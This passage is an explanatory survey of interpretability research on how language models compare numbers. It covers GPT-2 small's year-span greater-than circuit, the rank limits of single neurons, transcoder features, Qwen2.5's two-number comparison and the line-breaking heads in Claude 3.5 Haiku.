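The circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, out of 156 components. The heads pass the start year to MLPs 8 and 9, each MLP passes its output to the later ones, and all eleven components also connect directly to the logits. A head can feed the MLP in its own layer because attention comes first within a layer. Hanna and colleagues' conference poster lists an eighth head, 6.1. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda later used a different method to look inside MLP 10 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature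 Circuits* (2024), and traced start-year information back through head 9.1.

Tracing the circuit back from the later heads to the tokens shows that MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 shape the vector that those heads copy from the start year's position. MLPs therefore process the number both before and after attention moves it, but the comparison appears only afterwards.

### What the heads and MLPs write

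At the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs for every start year and plotted the results as a grid, with start years down the side and possible endings along the top. Two of the heads that feed MLP 8 produce a bright diagonal because they raise the start year itself above every other ending.

The grids for MLPs 9 and 10 have a bright triangle instead of the diagonal. Whatever the start year, these MLPs boost the endings above it. MLP 11 has a similar effect but boosts roughly the first 50 years after the start the most, which would keep the event from lasting implausibly long. MLP 8's grid has a diagonal instead of a triangle.

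GPT-2's attention heads mostly write a spike at the start year, and the MLPs turn it into a step that favours later years. An attention head could in principle make the comparison without an MLP, because only one of the numbers comes from the prompt and the other is each possible answer in turn. A head attending to "32" would need an output matrix that converts the vector for 32 directly into higher logits for 33 to 99.

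Patching each MLP's direct and indirect routes separately shows why MLP 8 looks different. The percentages are the drops in performance.

| Component | Endings it raises | Direct route patched | Indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | a diagonal that follows the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | all later years | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | all later years | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | about 50 later years | its only route | none |

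MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the MLPs above it. MLP 9 directly raises the output scores of the correct years and also provides input that the next two layers use, while MLP 10 mostly affects the output directly. As in the earlier worked example, these effects overlap, so they can't be added to get a total.

The study establishes that MLPs 9 to 11 produce the step, but it is still unclear what MLP 8 contributes. MLP 8 might only make the start year easier for later layers to use, or it might do part of the comparison in a form that the logit lens can't show, because the lens only detects vectors that already point towards output tokens.

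The logit lens also omits layer normalisation, and this omission could distort the patterns. To check, Hanna and colleagues patched the components' direct paths to the output and measured how the actual logits changed. The changes differed in size from the logit lens results but followed the same patterns.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

In the sufficiency test, the normal prompt reaches the logits only through the circuit's connections, and every other connection carries activations from the 01 prompt. The test is demanding because most of the model receives a start year that should push it towards wrong answers. The probability difference was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues give as 89.5% of the original. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%.

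The longer circuit, which goes back to the tokens, scored 71.5% on the same test, so the extension lowers the score very little. In that run, the inputs that determine where the heads attend still came from the normal prompt. The longer circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 builds the vector that the heads copy, but not how the heads find the start year.

The necessity test swaps the inputs, giving the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the normal one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones. One would expect this if GPT-2 behaved as though the war had begun in 1701. It would then favour the first 15 to 20 years after 1701, and those endings are too early for most start years in the dataset. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the model favours earlier years.

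In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) knocked out larger and larger parts of GPT-2 by patching in activations from the 01 prompts. Knocking out the whole model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone, which suggests that the amount of harm doesn't reliably measure how much of the mechanism is gone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The −36.6% is therefore good evidence that the start year reaches the answer through the circuit, but not a good measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

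Shi and colleagues also found that about half of the circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful, so it does not meet the original study's requirement that a circuit be minimal. The circuit was still significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's connections, so the search did find relevant connections but also included unnecessary ones.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ranked the million pairs by how far the circuit's output differed from the full model's. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. The worst cases had very late start years, such as 94, where only a few endings are valid and interference from a 01 prompt does the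 most damage. This circuit was the most robust of the three published circuits they tested.

### Where else GPT-2 uses the circuit

To test whether the circuit works beyond one sentence template, Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts that end in a two-digit number. They checked what GPT-2 predicts for each prompt and whether the same circuit is responsible. In the table, "recovery" is the share of GPT-2's performance that remains when only the year-span circuit receives the normal prompt.

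| Prompt | GPT-2's prediction | Year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | above YY, correct | 98.8% recovery |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from 17YY to 17 | above YY, correct | 88.9% recovery |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | above YY, correct | 67.8% recovery |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | above YY, wrong | over 90% recovery |
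| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | above YY, wrong | over 90% recovery |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself, wrong | not used |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | on both sides of YY | not used |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | often one above the last number, wrong | not used |

The price prompt is the most informative of the successes because it has nothing to do with dates, so the circuit can't just be a store of facts about how long historical events last. The model uses a somewhat different circuit for the number sequence, in which MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7, which in turn relies on heads 7.11 and 6.1. Recovery rose above 90% only after the researchers added these three components. An earlier version of the paper gives lower figures for the sequence, 52.7% without the three components and 82.8% with them.

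GPT-2 small also uses some components of the greater-than circuit to continue sequences. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how the model continues a series of numerals, number words or months by one step. For all three kinds of series, the model used head 7.11 to bring information about the series to the last position, followed by head 9.1 and MLP 9. In most cases, the logit lens did not show the right answer until after MLP 9, and removing that MLP reduced performance by over 90%.

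Lan and colleagues also identify head 9.1 as a successor head. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this term for heads that turn a member of an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". If head 9.1 does this with years, it raises the logit for 33 when the start year is 32, and 33 is already a correct answer. That might be why it is the one head whose direct effect on the logits stands out. If so, saying that heads carry the year and MLPs compare would slightly oversimplify the circuit, although adding one is not a general comparison.

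### Where the circuit misfires

GPT-2 small wrongly predicts a later year when a prompt gives the year a war ended, such as 1732, and asks when it started. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. The circuit causes both errors. When Hanna and colleagues patched its components on these prompts, GPT-2's answers improved. This is unusually strong evidence about what the circuit does. On the original task, later years are the correct ones, so the task can't show whether a component raises the probability of later years or of correct years. The errors show that these components raise the probability of later years even when those years are wrong.

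The circuit is also active when there is no reason to predict a later year over an earlier one. The researchers gave GPT-2 lists of years from one century in random order, so any year from that century was an equally reasonable continuation. After short lists, it mostly predicted years later than the last one. The share of earlier years increased with the length of the list and reached half when the list contained 20 years. The same circuit produced this preference, so GPT-2 seems to favor later years more or less by default when it sees a few years in a row.

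The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" produces the opposite failure. The circuit would give a correct answer here, but GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs and repeats YY. Some other part of the model, which the study doesn't identify, therefore controls when the circuit determines the answer, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Hanna and colleagues suggest that increasing years are common in the training text while decreasing ones are rare, and that a model this small has no capacity to spare for the rare case. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data or compare GPT-2 small with a larger model.

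### Has GPT-2 memorised the answers?

Hanna and colleagues hypothesise that the circuit lies between memorisation and generalisation. GPT-2 uses the same components for prices as for wars and dynasties, which would be unexpected if it had only memorised statements about wars and dynasties. But it fails at "smaller than", which a model with general mathematical knowledge should manage. They propose that GPT-2 may have memorised the greater-than response itself. On this view, it has learned which numbers to make more likely after each number, and it reuses this association in many contexts without a concept of order that it could reverse.

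The first half of this argument is solid, at least for the contexts tested. The second half is weaker, because the misfires are failures to choose the right operation. On the BC prompt, the circuit still raises the probability of numbers above YY, as it does everywhere else. A fully general comparison procedure would make the same mistake if the rest of the model used it at the wrong time. The failures show that GPT-2 can't do less-than, but they give little evidence about how it does greater-than.

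More prompts of the same kind also would not show whether GPT-2 small uses a memorized table or an algorithm, because both would give the same answer to every prompt. With 97 start years and 100 possible endings, a complete table has fewer than 10,000 entries, which is tiny for a model with 117 million parameters. Researchers usually distinguish the two by testing a model on numbers missing from its training data, but GPT-2 has certainly seen every two-digit number many times.

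The heads' outputs arrange the start years in numerical order, which an algorithm could use, but removing the directions that show this order made little difference to performance. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a substitute for GPT-2's MLPs, made of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. One feature was active before the largest numbers in a text, including years, prices and percentages. Another affected the predicted year only when the start year was 11, and looks much more like a single entry in a table.

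Goodfire selected these features using one prompt, about a war that began in 1711, so it is no surprise that some are specific to numbers around 11. The substitute may also divide the computation differently from the original MLPs. Still, GPT-2 small seems most likely to use a mixture of broad rules and special cases, which is close to what Hanna, Liu and Variengien proposed.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six larger models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for a table of whole answers to be practical, but all six models answered at least 98% of the test questions correctly. The circuits differed between model families, so GPT-2's way of comparing years is one of several.

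## How neurons inside an MLP add up to a comparison

The 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 of GPT-2 small together use a copied start year to raise the scores of later years. No single neuron can do this, because its activation only scales a fixed output vector, so it can't shift the cutoff to match the start year.

### Why one neuron cannot compare

Let $n(Y)$ be a neuron's activation when the start year is $Y$, and $b(y)$ the dot product of its output vector with the unembedding column for the ending $y$. Ignoring layer normalisation, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of $y$ is

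$$C(Y, y) = n(Y)\, b(y)$$

A table of one neuron's contributions, with a row for each start year and a column for each ending, has rank one because every row is the same list of numbers multiplied by the neuron's activation for that year. The rank of any table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it, which is also the smallest number of neurons that could produce it exactly.

For the years 1 to 4, the greater-than table has a 1 for every possible ending and a 0 for every impossible one:

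| Start year | Ending 1 | Ending 2 | Ending 3 | Ending 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the first three rows is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3. The table for GPT-2's task has 97 start years and rank 97. Hanna and colleagues make the same argument without the algebra.

GPT-2 doesn't need to reproduce this table exactly to score well. A single neuron that always raises later endings more than earlier ones would rank every possible ending above every impossible one, whatever the start year. If its effect were strong enough, nearly all the probability would go to 99, and the probability difference would be close to perfect. But one neuron can't reproduce the jump in GPT-2's probabilities just after the start year. A neuron that produced the jump from 32 to 33 for a war that began in 1732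 and the jump from 50 to 51 for a war that began in 1750 would have to produce both jumps on both prompts.

A rough comparison takes far fewer than 97 neurons. The best rank-one table captures 81% of the greater-than table, measured by the squared size of the entries, and the best sum of ten rank-one tables captures 98%. The single rank-one table is a smooth slope that favours later endings, most strongly for early start years, and has no cutoff. Most of the extra neurons are needed to produce a sharp cutoff.

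### A comparison built by hand

Suppose there are four neurons, one for each year from 1 to 4. Neuron $k$ has activation 1 when the start year is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and its output vector lowers only the score of ending $k$.

| Start year | Active neurons | Endings lowered | Endings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
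| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

If each active neuron subtracts 5, a start year of 2 gives the four endings scores of −5, −5, 0 and 0. After the softmax, endings 3 and 4 each have a probability of 49.7%, and endings 1 and 2 each have about 0.3%. Each neuron tests the start year against a single threshold, and only the sum of their outputs compares it with all the endings. For a start year of 4, all the scores drop by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities, but no ending is correct in that case anyway.

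A ReLU neuron doesn't have an activation of exactly 1 above its threshold, because its activation keeps growing with the input. Two ReLU units with neighbouring thresholds fix this:

$$\mathrm{step}_k(Y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Y - k + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Y - k)$$

For $k = 2$, start year 1 gives 0 − 0 = 0, start year 2 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and start year 4 gives 3 − 2 = 1. The second unit stops the rise that the first one starts. Activations can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from giving the second unit the opposite output vector. A single growing unit per ending would also get the comparison right without the flat step, but it would lower endings far below the start year much more than those just below it.

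Neighbouring steps can share neurons. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Y - 2)$ can both stop step 2 and start step 3 if its output vector raises ending 2 and lowers ending 3. Four neurons are then enough for the four years, and this is the minimum because the table of lowered scores has rank 4. By the same method, GPT-2's two-digit endings would require about a hundred of MLP 10's neurons.

With fewer neurons, the cutoff moves in coarser steps. If there were one step per decade, each step would lower the scores of all ten endings in a decade once the start year reached the last of them. For a war that began in 1732, the scores of endings 00 to 29 would drop, but those of 30, 31 and 32 would wrongly stay the same. The cutoff would be exact for start years ending in 9 and at most nine years off for the rest.

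This construction shows that a small MLP can make the comparison, provided that one direction in its input grows steadily with the start year. Another set of 97 neurons could instead act as a memorised table, with each neuron active for just one start year and raising all the endings after it. We can only tell whether GPT-2 uses either method by examining its neurons.

### What the neurons in MLP 10 do

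Hanna and colleagues path patched the direct route from MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits, one neuron at a time, using activations from the 01 prompts. Patching most neurons had almost no effect on the probability difference. They plotted the contributions $n(Y)\,b(y)$ of the ten neurons that mattered most as grids of start years against endings.

These grids look different from the hand-built neurons. The fourth most important neuron raises the later endings whatever the start year, like the smooth slope of the best rank-one table. The third most important contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a clear pattern for the others. The tenth lowers all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. Lowering all endings by a similar amount hardly favours one year over another, but it moves probability from years to other tokens. For such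 late start years, nearly all the endings are impossible.

The ten grids add up to an imperfect greater-than comparison. With the top 100 or 200 neurons (200 is 6.5% of the layer), the scores rise consistently between the start year and the year after it. The other neurons have near-zero effects when patched individually, but many small contributions could still add up. The choice of measure probably also affects which neurons rank highest. The probability difference doesn't require a sharp cutoff, so it tends to rank neurons with broad effects above those that sharpen the cutoff.

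Adding the grids is valid only if the neurons' direct effects on the logits are additive, but layer normalisation could make them interact. Hanna and colleagues checked this by patching the ten neurons as a group, and the result was identical to the sum of the ten separate patches. They also report that the other MLPs spread the computation across many neurons in the same way.

### Does GPT-2 use the order of the years?

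The hand-built comparison needs an input that increases with the start year. To look for one, Hanna and colleagues took 97 prompts, one per start year, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the first two directions, the inputs to MLP 8 lie in order of start year, increasing clockwise. The outputs of head 7.10, which is part of the circuit, follow the same order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, are not ordered by year.

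This order already exists in the token embeddings, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads therefore only have to bring the two groups together and move the information to the last position.

Two removal tests did not show that the comparison depends on this order. Removing the PCA directions had little effect on performance. The second test used LEACE, a method that edits activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen property from them. When Hanna and colleagues used it to remove the start year from the heads' output, the probability difference was still 64.7%, compared with 81.7% for the unmodified model.

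If MLP 10 relied entirely on a direction that grows with the start year, as the hand-built version does, LEACE should have done much more damage. The drop of 17 percentage points suggests that linearly readable information plays some part, but MLP 10 may also use nonlinear information, which LEACE leaves in place. For example, suppose a number $x$ in the stream is 0 for early start years, +1 for late odd ones and −1 for late even ones. With equal numbers of odd and even years, the average of $x$ is the same for early and late years, so a linear probe can't separate them. Two ReLU units with opposite input vectors can, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0 for early years and 1 for late ones. It is unknown whether GPT-2 encodes years in a similar way.

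### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

The patterns of individual neurons are hard to interpret, partly because a neuron is often active for several unrelated things in text. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP that researchers train to compute nearly the same outputs with few units active at a time. These units are called features. Dunefsky and colleagues use the form

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

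where $x$ is the MLP's input, $z$ holds the feature activations, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the output vector of one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP's output. The second, the sum of the activations, discourages having many features active, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A sparse autoencoder, a related tool, reconstructs activations from those same activations. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can describe the computation in between. Their transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, eight for every neuron.

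The rank argument applies to transcoders too, because a feature's activation also scales a fixed output vector. A few features can therefore approximate greater-than but can't reproduce the full table.

Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 year-span prompts to test whether features describe MLP 10 more compactly than neurons do. They ranked the features by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept only the top few, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. Then they did the same with MLP 10's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. The paper doesn't give an exact ratio of neurons to features.

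Each of the most important features was active for start years within a certain range and raised the endings that followed. Together they form a coarse staircase like the one with a step per decade, except that they raise possible endings instead of lowering impossible ones. The curve in the PCA plot may explain the ranges. If the start years lie along an arc, a unit with a threshold along a single direction can be active for one stretch of the arc and inactive on both sides.

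Keeping transcoder features worked better than keeping the same number of neurons up to about two dozen, but beyond that the features' performance dropped sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the drop to one feature, number 5315, and performance recovered when they removed it. They suggest it may have hurt performance because its effect was much flatter across the year endings than that of the useful features. That can't be the full explanation, because a completely flat boost wouldn't favour wrong years over right ones.

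### Are the features a better description than the neurons?

More recent work on larger models weakens the case for building circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from features.

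According to Arora and colleagues, neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Researchers often compared features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the activations of its hidden neurons, and switching to the hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. Researchers also used a noisier method to estimate which units matter. Dunefsky and colleagues used hidden neurons, so the first problem doesn't apply to the year task, but something like the second may. A neuron's activation can vary a lot across prompts without having much effect on the year logits, so ranking neurons by effect might have narrowed the gap between neurons and features.

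A transcoder's features may also largely duplicate the neurons they are meant to replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose input and output vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations, depending on model size.

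Features other than the neuron features seem to have a weaker connection to the MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the others together only about 0.05. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With one million features each, the two transcoders in a pair shared only about 22,000, and about half of those were neuron features.

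The pattern holds for addition in at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the transcoder features that contribute to addition there are neuron features, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders still do better than single neurons on some specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. On the text that activated the chosen unit most, the transcoder's feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never were. A feature that combines a few neurons can be easier to interpret than any of them, even if it is unclear whether the model uses that combination.

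Goodfire's substitute for GPT-2's MLPs, which produced the feature specific to the start year 11, doesn't show what happens inside MLP 10. It is a cross-layer transcoder, a design that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, so one feature can represent work that MLPs 8 to 11 share. In two such transcoders for other models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, though they call this evidence preliminary.

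They also did not test GPT-2, which has plain MLPs rather than the gated ones in the models they examined. The year-range features in MLP 10 might be close copies of individual neurons or combinations of several. Comparing the features' input and output vectors with those of the layer's 3,072 neurons would show which is the case.

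## Comparing two numbers given in the prompt

In the year task, GPT-2 compares one number from the prompt with every possible ending at once. When the question is which of 60 and 10 is larger, the prompt contains both numbers and only two answers make sense. The model has to combine information about both numbers, compare them and name the larger one. Hindupur and colleagues traced these steps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and traced some of them to individual neurons.

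### Earlier evidence from prices and birth years

Earlier studies had found where models hold the information for a comparison, but not which components do the comparing. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They told it to answer yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right.

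Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms for the task and searched Alpaca for the variables of each. They used Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. One algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and another checks both limits separately. Interchange accuracy for these two was at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. It peaked at about 72% for the other two, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that treats the range as a single variable, where a random rotation scores about 60%. Alpaca therefore seems to check the price against the limits, but the search does not show which heads or MLPs do this.

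El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested comparisons in which the model has to recall the numbers, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. In Llama 3 8B, five directions in the vectors at the two names were enough to predict birth years with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.8. Pushing the second name's vector along the first of these directions changed more answers than pushing it in a random direction. The advantage was small for latitudes, but Llama got only 56% of those comparisons right before the intervention. The measure counts any changed answer, so it doesn't show that pushing the vector toward a later birth year moves the answer the right way.

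### A test that transfers the position

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen one solved example followed by the question, as in "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12. The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

The patching tests change one of the two numbers. Suppose the clean prompt has 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt has 12 and 61. Without a patch, Qwen answers the corrupted prompt with 61. When a patch from the clean run succeeds, Qwen answers 12, which is not the larger number in either prompt. The patch has transferred the information that the first number is larger, so Qwen gives the first number in the corrupted prompt. This test is stricter than usual because a patch that only copied the digits of 99 could not produce 12.

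Qwen writes its answer one digit at a time, so the researchers scored the first digit and used only pairs of numbers that had different first digits and were more than 10 apart.

### Two directions make a plane

After layer 13, the vectors for different numbers at the first number's position lie along a curve, but DAS found a single direction $u$ that controls the answer. A vector's coordinate along $u$ increases roughly with the logarithm of the number, so doubling the number changes the coordinate by about the same amount whether the number is 10 or 40.

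In layer 14, head 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and adds a copy along a new direction $v_1$. The stream at that position already holds the second number along another direction, $v_2$. The part of the stream that matters for the comparison is then

$$x = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are increasing functions. The two directions are almost perpendicular (their cosine is −0.08), so each pair of numbers has its own point on a plane. If both numbers used the same direction and the same function, 60 and 10 would give the same sum as 10 and 60, and later layers could not tell which number was larger. The original direction $u$ was much closer to $v_2$ than $v_1$ is, so the head also moves the first number out of the second one's way.

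The table gives the share of 400 test cases in which each patch made Qwen choose the predicted position.

| Patch | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| At the first number: $u$ only, after layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| At the first number: whole stream, after layer 13 | 7% | not tested |
| At the second number: whole stream, after layer 13 | 0% | 98% |
| At the second number: $v_2$ only, after layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
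| At the second number: $v_1$ only, in head 14's output | 46% | 0% |
| At the second number: the plane, before layer 14's MLP | 81% | 95% |
| At the second number: whole stream, after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |

After layer 13, the stream at the second number's position transfers changes in the second number but never in the first. After layer 14, it transfers changes in both. The plane accounts for nearly all of this effect with only two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. Other components besides head 14 probably also write the first number there, because patching $v_1$ in the stream just before the MLP raised the success rate from 46% to 71%.

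Patching the direction $u$ alone worked in 94% of cases, but patching the whole vector that contains it worked in only 7%, and it is unclear why. The direction could therefore be a DAS shortcut, whereas the whole-stream patch supports the plane. A second DAS run from a different starting point found almost the same direction, so $u$ is not an accident of one training run.

### Neurons that compare part of the range

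A straight line in the plane separates the points where the first number is larger from those where the second is. But a linear readout would give a much weaker signal for close numbers. If the encoding were exactly logarithmic, 60 and 10 would be 90 times as far apart as 51 and 50. The model must give an equally clear answer in both cases, which requires nonlinear neurons, as the sharp cutoff in the year task did.

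Qwen's neurons compare the two numbers in two stages. In layer 14, some neurons are active only when the numbers fall within a certain range, and others compare the numbers within such a range. Qwen's neurons are gated, and a gate can restrict a neuron to one region of the plane formed by the two numbers. In layer 15, neurons combine these local results to cover the full range of both numbers. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is larger.

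Several of the layer 15 neurons write to the same direction in the residual stream, which then encodes whether the first or second number is larger. The researchers fitted this direction on prompts that differed in the first number. Patching it worked in every test case of that kind, but in only 66% of cases where the second number had changed, so one direction may not capture the whole result of the comparison.

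Hindupur and colleagues searched for the neurons with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching without a separate run for each of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers. Twelve neurons, six per layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. The researchers then patched the plane while freezing these twelve at their activations from the corrupted run, which made the patch work significantly less often.

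This freezing test shows that the patch acts partly through the twelve neurons, but not that Qwen fails without them, because other neurons might compensate. Hindupur and colleagues say that they have mostly shown sufficiency and do not claim necessity.

Another limitation is that the tens digits differed in every pair used for patching, so a model that compared only those digits could pass all of these tests. Qwen must do more than that, since it also compares 51 and 50 correctly, but the patching tests don't show that the same neurons determine the answer in such close cases.

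El-Shangiti and colleagues' experiment fits the same timeline. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on birth years, and their interventions at the second name stopped having any effect at around layer 16, as one would expect if Qwen has finished comparing by then and no longer uses the numbers themselves.

### Three numbers and a "largest so far" flag

Given three numbers, Qwen computes a flag at each number's position that marks whether that number is the largest so far. The flag at the second number cannot depend on the third.

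| Numbers | Flag at the second number | Flag at the third number | Position of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 90 | yes | yes | third |
| 40, 90, 60 | yes | no | second |
| 90, 40, 60 | no | no | first |

The maximum is always the last number with a "yes", or the first number if neither flag is set. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen may read the flags this way, but they have not tested the idea. They found a head in layer 20 that attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number, though how it finds that number is still unknown.

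The computation at the third number resembles the one for pairs. In layer 14, head 14 brings in the first number and head 18 brings in the second, and the three encodings add up in a three-dimensional space. MLP neurons again compare within limited ranges, and the flag appears after layer 15.

The evidence is weaker than for pairs. Patches often shifted the logits without changing the answer, so the researchers measured that shift instead. Changing the second number had little effect at the third number's position, which suggests that Qwen relies on the flag it already computed at the second number.

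### Comparing through curves

Models don't always compare numbers with straight-line encodings and MLPs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku should break the line.

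Haiku has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width, which it infers from earlier lines. A linear probe can predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, even though the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count within these six dimensions, Haiku's line-breaking changed.

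Attention heads make this comparison. A head's attention score is a dot product between a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one, here the last line break. To detect that the line is almost full, the score has to peak when the count is slightly below the width. With each number on a single line, this is impossible. If the count $i$ becomes $ai$ and the width $k$ becomes $bk$, the score is

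$$ai \cdot bk = ab\,ik$$

which just keeps growing with both numbers when $ab$ is positive. At a count of 42, a width of 100 would get twice the score of a width of 50, although the wider line has far more room left.

On a circle, the same operation can detect a match. Let $\theta_i = 2\pi i/T$ be the angle for the number $i$, with a period $T$ longer than any line. If the head rotates the query by the angle for 8 characters, the score is

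$$\cos(\theta_i + \theta_8 - \theta_k)$$

and it is highest when $i + 8 = k$, whatever the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its "boundary heads" work in much the same way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices have transformed them, the cosine comes close to 1 where the count is slightly less than the width.

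One such head would not be precise enough. For example, one of the heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku combines several heads that rotate by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances from the end of the line.

Haiku then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, and this step looks much more like Qwen's. Near the end of the model, the two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. (An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.)

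### When does a model use the curve?

The two studies suggest that the encoding needed to compare two numbers depends on which component compares them. An attention score multiplies two vectors, so a head needs curved encodings to detect that two numbers match or nearly match. An MLP neuron gets both numbers in a single sum and can apply a threshold to their difference, so straight encodings are enough. This would explain why Qwen can compare numbers without using the curvature in their vectors, and why Haiku needs little curvature once the remaining space and the word length have been brought together.

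The information a model needs also depends on the question. Answering "Which is larger?" requires only the sign of the difference, while answering "Is the line nearly full?" requires its approximate size. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that don't repeat in a cycle. Curved representations may be more useful for quantities that do, such as months.

Gurnee and colleagues also cite precision as a reason for the curve. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on one line, the largest would need very long vectors, and layer normalisation removes differences in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long. Range alone can't be the explanation, because Qwen compares 90 two-digit numbers along single directions, while the final step in Haiku involves only numbers from about 1 to 15. Qwen may still need the curve for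 very close numbers, which the patching tests left out.

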